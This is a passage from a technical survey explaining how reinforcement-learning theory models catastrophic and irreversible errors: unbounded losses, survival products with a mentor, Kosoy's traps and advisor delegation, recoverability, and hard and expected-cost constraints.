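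Liaw and Plaut's algorithm avoids the first problem by abstaining on inputs more than about ln T from 0, a radius that grows with the horizon T. It divides the region inside that radius into small cubes. In each cube, it commits until the rewards there show that committing does harm, after allowing for noise and variation within the cube, and then abstains from that point on. Over 10,000 rounds the radius is about 9.2, so no single commitment can lose much more than 9.2L. The agent still makes mistakes, but each loss is small when averaged over the horizon.

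For independent inputs from any fixed distribution, the algorithm guarantees

E[Reg(T)] = O((L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)).

O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the regret from learning inside the trusted region. The second is the reward the agent may forgo by abstaining outside it. As the region grows, the probability of an input outside it tends to zero, so both terms are sublinear.

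But average regret can fall very slowly. With the Cauchy inputs from the simulations, about 7% of inputs lie outside the trusted region at T = 10,000, and 4.6% still do at T = 1,000,000. The first term also falls more slowly as the dimension n increases. Ignoring logarithms, cutting average regret tenfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds when n = 1 and a trillion times as many when n = 10. Over 10,000 rounds, the algorithm divides a one-dimensional region into about 400 intervals, but a three-dimensional region into more than 800,000 cubes, so it cannot try most of them. The algorithm also needs to know L and the noise level in advance. The theorem shows that an agent can learn safely without help in this model, but the guarantee is useful in practice only when a few numbers can describe the situation.

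### Why a large loss is not a permanent one

An unbounded loss represents the size of a disaster but not its permanence. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent's actions do not affect the inputs it sees later. After a loss of a million, the next input comes from the same distribution as before and the agent has the same two actions, so the loss does not change the best value it can attain from then on. Every loss that occurs is also finite, even when the expected loss is infinite, so an agent that earns 1 per round afterwards offsets a loss of M in M rounds.

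In case 2, the single large loss, the agent gets −999 in one step where an agent that avoided the event gets 1, so its regret is 1,000 at every horizon. Its average regret per step is 1 at T = 1,000, 0.1 at T = 10,000 and 0.001 at T = 1,000,000. In case 3, the closed trap, regret grows by 1 at every step, so the average is 1 at every horizon.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed time horizon T, since a long enough horizon makes any loss negligible. They suggest a model with inescapable trap states, in which an error can be unconditionally catastrophic.

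The difference between a very large loss and a permanent one may not matter for a machine with a known working life. If a drone will make only 10,000 flights, a loss of 10,000 is practically impossible to recover, so size is a reasonable stand-in for permanence. The difference matters more for existential catastrophe, since Greaves's condition of permanence excludes even a huge loss if everything then returns to normal. A reward of minus infinity could never be offset, but it works like a prohibition and is better treated as a constraint.

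### Survival as a product

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) redefines the reward as a probability. The payoff μₜ, a number between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, which equals its chance of getting through all T rounds without catastrophe. The rounds do not have to be independent, because each payoff already assumes survival up to that point.

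The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what the mentor would do with the current input. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's:

R_T = Π μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μₜ(xₜ, agent's action).

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. The agent can therefore learn only from the mentor's answers.

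In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, a follow-up, Plaut and colleagues use the difference between the logarithms of the two products, which turns the products into sums. On this scale, a 50% chance of survival is a loss of 0.69, a 1% chance is a loss of 4.6, and certain catastrophe is an infinite loss, so payoffs of exactly zero need separate treatment. The multiplicative objective then becomes an additive one with unbounded losses, as in Liaw and Plaut's model. Liaw and Plaut's agent can earn up to 1 in later rounds and offset an earlier loss, but in the multiplicative model no payoff is greater than 1, so no logarithm is greater than 0 and no later round can raise the chance of survival again.

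A low average risk is therefore not good enough. Call the chance of catastrophe in a round, given survival so far, the hazard. Suppose that the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's hazard in round t is 1/(t + 1), that is, 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. Its chance of surviving T rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1).

Over 10,000 rounds, the hazards add up to 8.8, which is also the additive regret because the mentor's payoff is always 1. The average regret per round is below 0.001 and tends to zero, so the agent meets the usual standard of sublinear regret, but its chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is 1 in 10,001.

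Now let the hazard fall faster, as 1/(t + 1)². The chance of surviving round t is then t(t + 2)/(t + 1)². When these fractions are multiplied together, almost everything cancels, leaving

(T + 2)/(2(T + 1)),

which tends to one half. The total hazard never exceeds 0.645, however long the run. In ordinary online learning, where regret often grows like √T, this would be an excellent result. Here it means that about half of all long runs end in catastrophe.

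Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as the horizon T grows. They call this subconstant regret. The sum of hazards cannot shrink as rounds are added during a run, but it can be smaller for a longer horizon, because an agent that knows it will act for longer can be more careful from the first round. For example, if the hazard is 1/T² in every round, the total over T rounds is 1/T.

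| Hazard in round t | Total hazard, T = 100 | Survival, T = 100 | Total hazard, T = 10,000 | Survival, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1) | 4.2 | 1.0% | 8.8 | 0.01% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.64 | 50.5% | 0.64 | 50.0% |
| 1/T² | 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

Plaut and colleagues also prove that if the mentor is at least as safe as the agent in every round, the difference between the products is at most the difference between the sums. An algorithm that drives total additive regret to zero therefore drives the extra risk of catastrophe to zero.

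### What a mentor can and cannot guarantee

An agent that asked the mentor in every round would have no regret, but it would never become self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues therefore also want the number of queries to be sublinear in the horizon, so that the agent asks in a shrinking fraction of rounds. To let the agent learn from the answers, they assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. Taking the mentor's action for x′ on input x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the payoff by at most L‖x − x′‖.

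This assumption is not sufficient. By their impossibility theorem, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries has worst-case expected regret that tends to 1 as T grows. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain not to survive, although the mentor is certain to. The theorem holds even if the inputs are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

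The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a small hazard that is zero at the edges of the section and highest in the middle. A separate coin flip for each section decides which action is safe, so a query in one section reveals nothing about the others.

With a million rounds, 100 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 9,900 of the sections, so on average it takes the wrong action in about half of all rounds. Each wrong action has a hazard of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent has no way to detect these small risks, and nearly half a million of them add up to a total hazard of about 12, which leaves a chance of survival of roughly 4 in a million.

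The positive theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophe were impossible. The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension both measure how easily a class of policies can fit arbitrary patterns. The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that are not too concentrated in one place. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of queries both tend to zero. The mentors in the impossibility proof satisfy neither condition, because over all horizons they can follow any sequence of coin flips.

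The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It occasionally queries the mentor at random and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. In other rounds it picks a policy from the list according to the weights. Before taking the action the policy recommends, it looks for a similar input for which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if it finds none. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the hazard of each one. With one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and L = 1, the proof allows on the order of 100 mistakes with a hazard of about 1 in 10,000 each, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the total extra risk is about 1%.

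With n-dimensional inputs, regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). By the same rough estimate, an agent would make about 100,000 queries in a million rounds when n = 1, and about 720,000 when n = 10. As with Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, the guarantee becomes much weaker as the number of input dimensions grows. The follow-up by Plaut and colleagues starts from any suitable algorithm that learns well when catastrophe is impossible and adds the rule of asking for help with unfamiliar inputs, so the approach does not depend on one particular method of weighting policies.

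The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 90% chance of survival, the theorem guarantees the agent a chance close to 90%. If the mentor is sure to cause a catastrophe eventually, the guarantee has no value in the long run. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

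Local generalization is a restrictive assumption, but Plaut and colleagues prove that without it the guarantee fails even for very simple mentor policies and uniformly random inputs. In their proof, any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, and an agent that makes sublinearly many queries is almost certain to depart from it at least once. The positive theorem therefore covers dangers that increase gradually with unfamiliarity, but not cases where two situations look almost the same and the right action in one is fatal in the other.

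The follow-up responds with the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, Plaut and colleagues argue, a good description of the situation would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent needs only a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, not the description itself. This is reasonable, but most of the difficulty remains in the detector, which would have to recognize a sudden jump in risk before the agent had ever seen one.

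### Final by stipulation

The product treats catastrophe as final because Plaut and colleagues define it as an event after which later rounds do not matter. The model contains no state after the catastrophe, so it cannot represent what anyone might do then. Whoever sets the payoffs has to decide beforehand which events nobody can recover from.

In each test case, the modeler has to answer the question about recovery before calculating the payoff. If the closed trap counts as a catastrophe, an action that is sure to lead there has a payoff of 0. If the single large loss also counts, an action that is sure to cause it has a payoff of 0 too, even though the agent is back to normal one step later. Entering the trap with a narrow exit could have a payoff of 0.01, but only if the modeler already knows the chance of escape. For the trap with an unused exit, the payoff depends on whether "irreparable"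 refers to what the agent will do or to what it could do.

The product also weights all catastrophes equally. Plaut and colleagues count serious medical errors and discriminatory prison sentences as catastrophes, alongside cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An action with a 1% chance of wrecking one robotic vehicle has the same payoff, 0.99, as an action with a 1% chance of causing human extinction. The product doesn't measure usefulness either, so an agent that stays safe by achieving nothing gets a perfect score.

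In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues partly address the lack of scale. They suggest that additive regret over the same payoffs can represent total irreversible damage instead of the chance of a single catastrophe. A payoff of 0.9 could then stand for a small permanent harm and a payoff of 0.1 for a much larger one, and several harms could accumulate during a run. Their algorithm drives this total to zero as well. Irreversibility is still an assumption, because the payoffs record how much harm an action does, not whether anyone could later repair it.

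## Trap states and the permanent loss of attainable value

The product model makes catastrophe final by definition. A decision process can instead represent what the agent can still do after a catastrophe, so the modeler can work out whether recovery is possible. The central concept is the trap, a state that permanently lowers the best attainable value once the agent enters it. Traps also make learning much harder, even when no single step causes a large loss.

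### Heaven or Hell

In the simplest example, only one of the agent's choices matters. One action leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is 0 forever. The agent does not know which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the Heaven or Hell problem, but the idea is older. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes two environments in which the first output fixes all later rewards, and observes that no single agent can perform well in both.

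Suppose the first action leads to Heaven in environment A and the second does in environment B. If the initial step gives no reward, an agent that takes the first action with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)(T − 1) in A and p(T − 1) in B. These add up to T − 1 for every p, so the agent's expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two environments. Over 10,000 steps this lower bound is about 5,000, or half a unit per step, and the average does not fall over longer horizons.

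A better learning algorithm would not help, because the agent has no evidence before its first action and cannot use the evidence it gets afterwards. Liaw and Plaut's second theorem gives a similar result, but it requires losses that grow with the horizon, whereas every reward here is 0 or 1.

Partial knowledge reduces the regret without changing how it grows. An agent that is rightly 99% confident in one of the actions still has an expected regret of 0.01 per step, forever. A cautious agent also loses value. If a third action guarantees 0.5 per step forever, an agent that takes it gives up 0.5 per step compared with Heaven. Plaut and colleagues describe the general dilemma as one in which the agent can't ignore an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, but can't risk it either, because it might lead to disaster. To guarantee sublinear regret, a theorist must either exclude such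 pairs of environments or give the agent some source of information besides trial and error.

### A definition based on long-run value

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines traps by asking what an increasingly patient agent could still achieve. The definition starts from the best attainable value, multiplied by 1 − γ:

V(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · max_π E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so this factor makes it worth exactly 1 for any discount factor. Kosoy then lets γ approach 1:

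V⁰(s) = lim V(s, γ) as γ → 1.

With finitely many states and actions, this limit always exists and equals the best average reward per step the agent can achieve in the long run. The long-run value of an action, Q⁰(s, a), is the average of V⁰ over the states the action may lead to. An action is safe if no other action available in that state has a higher Q⁰. An unsafe action enters a trap, meaning it destroys long-run value the agent could have kept.

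In case 1, the temporary setback, normal reward resumes after 100 steps, so the best attainable value just after the event is γ¹⁰⁰. This is 0.37 for γ = 0.99, 0.90 for γ = 0.999 and 0.99 for γ = 0.9999, and it approaches 1 as γ does. In case 2, the single large loss, the value is 0 for γ = 0.999 and 0.9 for γ = 0.9999, and it also approaches 1 as γ does. (Kosoy's rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a modeler can rescale any bounded range to fit.) In the closed trap, the value is 0 for every γ.

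Kosoy also measures the loss from nonfatal errors, using the slope of V as γ changes. Near γ = 1, the slope is about 100 for the temporary setback and 1,000 for the single large loss, which is the total reward lost in each case. The loss of normalized value is roughly this slope times 1 − γ, so it disappears as the agent becomes more patient, while the loss from a trap remains.

The table applies the definition to all six cases, assuming that an avoidable action caused the event. The last column gives the long-run regret per step of the agent's policy.

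| Case | V⁰ before | V⁰ after | Trap? | Long-run regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary setback | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |
| 2. Single large loss | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |
| 3. Closed trap | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 4. Trap with a narrow exit | 1 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.99 |
| 5. Trap with an unused exit | 1 | 1 | No | 1 |
| 6. Permanent plateau | 100 | 1 | Yes | 99 |

The 0.01 in case 4 is an average. One entry in 100 leads to a state with an exit, where V⁰ is 1, and the others lead to a state where V⁰ is 0. An agent that reaches the state with an exit has lost nothing in the long run, but its action was still unsafe under this definition. Greaves's definition is also based on an event's expected effect.

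Kosoy's definition, unlike Greaves's, counts any permanent, avoidable loss of attainable value, even a loss of 0.1%. If there were a 99% chance that an exit existed, V⁰ would fall only to 0.99, but entering would still be unsafe as long as the agent could have stayed out. A trap is therefore closer to irreversible harm in general than to existential catastrophe, which must also be large.

Despite its name, Case 5 is not a trap, because the agent could leave at any time. Even staying put is safe under Kosoy's definition, since the exit will still be there at the next step. A single delay loses no value in the limit, but an agent that delays forever never gains the value of leaving, so a policy can have linear regret even when every action it takes is safe.

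Case 6 is a trap even though the agent's income never changes, because V⁰ measures what the agent could achieve. V⁰ falls by 99%, the same proportion as in case 4.

The definition also excludes losses that nobody could have prevented. At least one action is always safe, because safety only requires an action to be as good as the best alternative. If every available action leads to Hell, they are all safe. All actions in Hell itself are also safe, because there is nothing left to lose. This fits Greaves's point that humanity's eventual extinction is not in itself a catastrophe.

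### Traps and absorbing states

An absorbing state is one that the agent never leaves, which may be harmless or even ideal. Heaven, for example, is absorbing, and entering it is the best thing the agent can do. A trap need not be absorbing. On the plateau in case 6, the agent might move freely among a thousand states and return to each as often as it likes, without ever reaching the state with a reward of 100.

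Traps can also be nested. An agent that has lost half its attainable value may still be able to lose the rest, and an action that loses the rest is also unsafe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second existential catastrophe, in which people under a permanent regime lose their last chance of escape, has this structure. V⁰ can represent a series of such losses, whereas the product model ends at the first catastrophe. V⁰ also differs from the notion of a dead end, which concerns whether failure is certain and does not require a reward.

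### How most theory avoids traps

A common assumption is that someone periodically returns the agent to the start. With a reset every 100 steps, an agent in the Heaven or Hell problem loses at most about 100 units in its first episode and then knows which action to take. Over 10,000 steps its average regret is at most 0.01, and it keeps falling. Kosoy notes that algorithms for general classes of environments take full advantage of the resets and eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot if the simulator leaves out details that matter.

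Other work assumes that the process is communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. The regret bounds then depend on the diameter D, the number of steps the agent needs on average to get from one state to another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites a bound on total regret of roughly D·S·√(A·T) after T steps in a process with S states and A actions. With D = 10, S = 20 and A = 4, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret is 0.4 per step after a million steps and 0.04 after 100 million. In the Heaven or Hell problem the diameter is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

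A weakly communicating process may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (2025) lists a bound for this broader class that replaces the diameter with a limit on how much total reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state. In the Heaven or Hell problem, this loss has no limit either.

A more general assumption comes from Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Their environments need not be Markov decision processes, so what happens next may depend on the agent's whole history. An environment is recoverable if

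sup_π |E^π*[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)]| → 0 as t → ∞.

Here π* is the optimal policy, h_t is the history before step t, and V* is normalized so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. The formula gives the difference in value between an agent that has acted optimally from the start and one that has followed the worst possible policy π until step t and then switches to the optimal one. An environment is recoverable if this difference approaches 0 as t grows. The closed trap is not recoverable, because the difference stays at 1. The trap with an unused exit is recoverable if the agent becomes patient enough over time, since switching to the optimal policy gets it out at once.

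Leike and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and some conditions on the discounting, regret is sublinear for any agent whose value approaches the best attainable value on average. One such agent uses Thompson sampling. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by probability, and acts on it for a while. The theorem covers a very wide range of environments but gives no rate at which average regret falls.

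Recoverability also depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. With a constant γ of 0.99, a 100-step setback removes 63% of the remaining value whether it happens at step 10 or step 10 million. An environment where such setbacks stay possible is therefore not recoverable, even though every setback ends. Leike and colleagues suggest a discount function, e^(−√t)/√t, that makes the agent look further ahead as time passes. With this function, the same setback removes 39% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and 5% at step 1,000,000.

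Without recoverability, even an agent that knows everything about its environment can have linear regret. Suppose it can either earn 0.4 per step forever, or take 1 now and enter a trap where it earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the normalized values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the optimal discounted policy is to enter the trap, even though the agent's undiscounted regret then grows by 0.4 per step.

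A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to judge the agent only from the states it has reached. Asymptotic optimality requires V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) to approach zero along the agent's own history. Both values are 0 in Hell, so an agent there meets this standard, although its ordinary regret over 10,000 steps is 9,999. Some regret measures for episodic learning also treat an earlier fall into a trap as given, because they compare the agent with a policy that made the same choices in earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one.

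Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to explore them, in case they contain something valuable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves the stronger result that, in sufficiently difficult environments, an agent that meets a strict version of this standard eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is its own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning permanently unable to destroy itself.

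### Delegation to an advisor

Kosoy allows traps and adds an advisor. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor. After delegating, it sees what the advisor did and which state followed. The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an unsafe action and that in every state it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The second condition is necessary because safe actions may achieve nothing, as in case 5. Kosoy's example is a row of slot machines. No choice affects later ones, so every choice is safe, but an advisor who picks machines at random never gets close to the best average payout. Always delegating to that advisor would do no better, so an agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and then work out which of them are best.

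The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behavior. At regular intervals it picks one at random, in proportion to its probability, and plans to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. After each observation, it updates the probabilities and removes hypotheses that have become too improbable.

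Delegating once to the advisor solves the Heaven or Hell problem. Under either hypothesis, the advisor would take only the action that leads to Heaven. Whichever action the agent plans to take, one of the hypotheses implies that the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates and the advisor takes the correct action.

Kosoy proves that normalized regret is at most on the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4), with about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) delegations. If we treat 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon and ignore constants, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses about 10% of the attainable value and delegates about 10 times. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it loses about 1% and delegates about 100 times. The agent may remove the true hypothesis by mistake, so it could still enter a trap. But an agent that fell into a serious trap early would lose a fixed share of the total value, so the regret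 bound implies that the probability of this must approach zero as the horizon grows.

However, the constants are large. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and two actions, ε = 0.1, and ordinary errors lose up to 100 units of reward. Normalized regret can't exceed 1, and even if the theorem's one unspecified constant is 1, the bound falls below that maximum only for horizons of about 3 billion steps. The result shows that learning among traps is possible in principle, but the guarantee is too weak to certify a practical system.

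### Infinitely many states

Kosoy's theorem applies to finite decision processes, but a robot or a driver rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee for processes with infinitely many states and irreversible transitions. As in the product model, the agent can ask a mentor and never observes rewards. Its regret is what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus what the agent earns, with each following its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

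The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with an algorithm that is told the correct action after every round, in a setting where catastrophe is impossible. In the first reduction, the algorithm is told the correct action in only k of T rounds on average, chosen at random, which multiplies the bound on its regret by at most T/k. The second adds the rule of asking for help with unfamiliar inputs, which yields the safe agent of the product model. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves that such an agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

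The third reduction works because the agent's behavior cannot depend on payoffs it never sees, so the guarantee holds for all allowed payoffs at once. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving to particular sets of states. To do well on all of them, the agent must have nearly the same chance as the mentor of being in any given set of states, including Hell.

To turn this into a statement about reward, they split regret into two parts:

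- state-based regret: what the mentor earns on the mentor's own path, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits
- action-based regret: what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits, minus what the agent's own actions earn there

Both parts of the regret count only immediate rewards. When the mentor is in Heaven and the agent is in Hell, all the regret is state-based, because the mentor's actions would earn nothing in Hell either. A measure based only on the states the agent had reached would omit state-based regret.

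If R is the agent's total additive regret in the catastrophe model over T steps, the state-based part is at most T·R and the action-based part is at most R. The factor T appears because one wrong transition can cause a loss of up to 1 at every later step. Over 10,000 steps, R = 0.01 limits the loss to about 100, or 0.01 per step, whereas R = 1 allows the agent to lose everything. Total regret in the catastrophe model must therefore itself approach zero.

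The final bounds on regret and queries both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. After 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret is about 0.01 when n = 1 but about 0.43 when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier bound for infinite state spaces has the same exponent but assumes that the agent can recover from every error, so replacing that assumption with a mentor doesn't make the exponent worse. The new result again requires local generalization, in this case for the transition probabilities.

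State-based regret doesn't distinguish a trap from a state with an exit that the agent fails to use. In case 5, suppose normal reward resumes one step after the agent takes the exit. The mentor's action in that state then earns 0 at that step, just as the agent's does, so the whole loss is state-based, as it is in Hell. The theorem limits both kinds of loss but doesn't determine which occurred.

The results also differ on case 6. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so if the mentor closes off the better route and stays on the plateau, an agent that does the same has no regret. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so losing the better route counts as a loss, but the result requires a sane advisor, who never closes off anything better.

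### Where the knowledge of traps comes from

Both guarantees take the value of each state from a reward function that the modeler chose. In Kosoy's model, every hypothesis contains the same known reward function, so the agent knows how good Heaven and Hell are and only has to learn which actions lead to them. Plaut and colleagues hide the reward from the agent but still use it to calculate regret. Neither model covers an agent, or a civilization, that is uncertain about what is worth preserving.

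The transition rules are also fixed in both models, though the agent doesn't know them at first, so a closed trap stays closed. If a future invention might open it, the modeler has to include that possibility from the start, which turns case 3 into something like case 4.

The most demanding assumption is that a mentor already knows how to avoid the traps. Plaut concedes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the framework "falls apart if no mentor is available". A surgical robot can learn from a surgeon, but humanity has no comparable mentor. Such a mentor would need to know which technologies and institutions permanently ruin a civilization, and people have no record of other civilizations to learn this from.

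Kosoy argues that relying on prior knowledge is not such a strong assumption, because the knowledge needed for any task a person can accomplish already exists, and the difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm. This is a good answer for a machine that learns from people, but it is less convincing for humanity, because nobody has yet shown that they can guide a civilization safely through the technologies of the coming centuries.

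But prior knowledge doesn't have to come from someone who has faced the same choice. The Heaven or Hell problem is hopeless because the agent can't learn anything about the two actions before choosing. If it could spend one step on a harmless test that revealed which was which, its regret would be 1 over any horizon, even though the trap would still exist. Governments can infer from the bombings of 1945, weapons tests and climate models that a nuclear war would be disastrous. Plaut and colleagues mention a similar kind of learning that their model leaves out: someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards.

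Knowledge of this kind can replace a mentor only if new dangers are similar enough to things people have already survived or can safely test. If people have no such evidence about a danger before the first attempt, humanity is in the same position as the agent choosing between Heaven and Hell, and the lower bound of (T − 1)/2 applies.

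## Constraints that may never be violated

An agent can also work under a prohibition instead of learning from a mentor where the traps are. Here a catastrophe is an event so bad that it must never happen, whatever the agent would gain. In models with traps or unbounded losses, the agent avoids disaster because disaster lowers its return, whereas a constrained decision process separates safety from reward. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximizes reward only among policies that keep the cost within a limit. The cost might be 1 when a forbidden event happens and 0 otherwise, or it might be a graded quantity such as the temperature of a reactor.

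### Limits on averages and limits on every run

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common kinds of constraint. Four are enough to show the main differences. In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t, ξ is the limit, P is probability, and the formulas omit discounting.

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ ξ |
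| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | P(sₜ is unsafe for some t) ≤ ξ |
| Cost at every step | P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t |
| Cumulative cost with probability 1 | P(Σ cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 |

The limit on expected cumulative cost is one of the most popular, because it has the same form as the return and standard methods carry over to it. But it is not a ban. Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The expected cost is then simply the probability of catastrophe, as Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada note in *Assured RL* (2020). A limit of 0.01 allows a policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe per episode. Over 1,000 independent episodes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

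1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%,

and the average number is ten. This calculation also assumes that a new episode starts as usual after each catastrophe.

A limit of exactly 0 allows no chance of a violation, because costs are never negative and any chance of a violation would raise their average above 0. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for this limit when any violation would be catastrophic. They object that most earlier work uses positive limits, such as 25 in a standard set of simulated tasks, although no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable.

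Even when some damage is tolerable, a limit on average damage only loosely limits the damage in a single run. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use an example with two actions. Going left gives a reward of 1 and does one unit of damage, and the agent can repeat it. Going right ends the run. If expected damage must not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. About a third of its runs exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in 38 reaches 20. If damage must stay within 5 with probability 1, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, which gives the same average reward of 5.

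### What "zero violation" means

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove that an agent can learn with "zero constraint violation", which sounds like a ban. Their condition is

P(C(πₖ) ≤ τ in every episode k) ≥ 1 − δ,

where πₖ is the policy the agent runs in episode k, C(πₖ) is its expected cost over the episode, τ is the limit and δ is a small probability of error. The agent commits a violation only when it runs a policy whose expected cost exceeds τ. With τ = 0.01, an agent could cause ten catastrophes in 1,000 episodes and still have a record of zero violation.

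The agent must run some policies to learn which ones respect the limit, and an arbitrary first choice might break it. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, whose known cost c₀ is below τ. The difference τ − c₀ is the slack. At first the agent runs only this policy and estimates costs from experience, adding a margin for uncertainty. Once its cautious estimate of the safe policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ (0.006 if c₀ = 0.002 and τ = 0.01), it starts to consider other policies. Among those whose cautious cost estimates are within the limit, it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

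Liaw and Plaut observe that results of this kind rest on two assumptions, known slack and a bound on the violation at each step. Together they let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability. An algorithm that Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyze shows how aggressive this can be. In each episode the agent chooses at random between the safe policy and a promising but unverified one. If the unverified policy's cost might be as high as w, the agent runs it with probability

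(τ − c₀)/(w − c₀).

With the same figures and w = 1, this is about 0.8%, or one episode in 125. Even if the unverified policy is certain to cause a catastrophe, which the agent can't rule out, the expected cost is at most 0.01, so the agent has obeyed the constraint.

Because these guarantees require slack, they do not apply when the limit is 0, the only limit that would turn an expected-cost constraint into a ban. Costs are never negative, so no policy's slack can exceed the limit, and a limit of 0 leaves no slack.

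Recent work has extended the guarantees without changing what they mean. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2025) covers environments with very large numbers of states, provided that known features describe them linearly. Its agent falls back on the safe policy only while it is unsure of that policy's cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) handles several objectives at once and suggests a conservative rule-based driving program as an example of a known safe policy. It also constrains single steps, but still limits only an expected cost, averaged over the situations the agent might be in at that step. If the agent knows no strictly safe policy, the paper can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant.

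Zuo and Stradi find the best possible guarantee for one version of the problem, in which the rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. Let d be the slack of the policy the agent starts with, and ρ the largest slack that any policy has. An earlier algorithm has regret of about √T/d over T episodes. Zuo and Stradi's agent first searches for a safer policy to fall back on, which reduces regret to about

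√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, this cuts the bound from 100,000 to 2,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm that respects the limit can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

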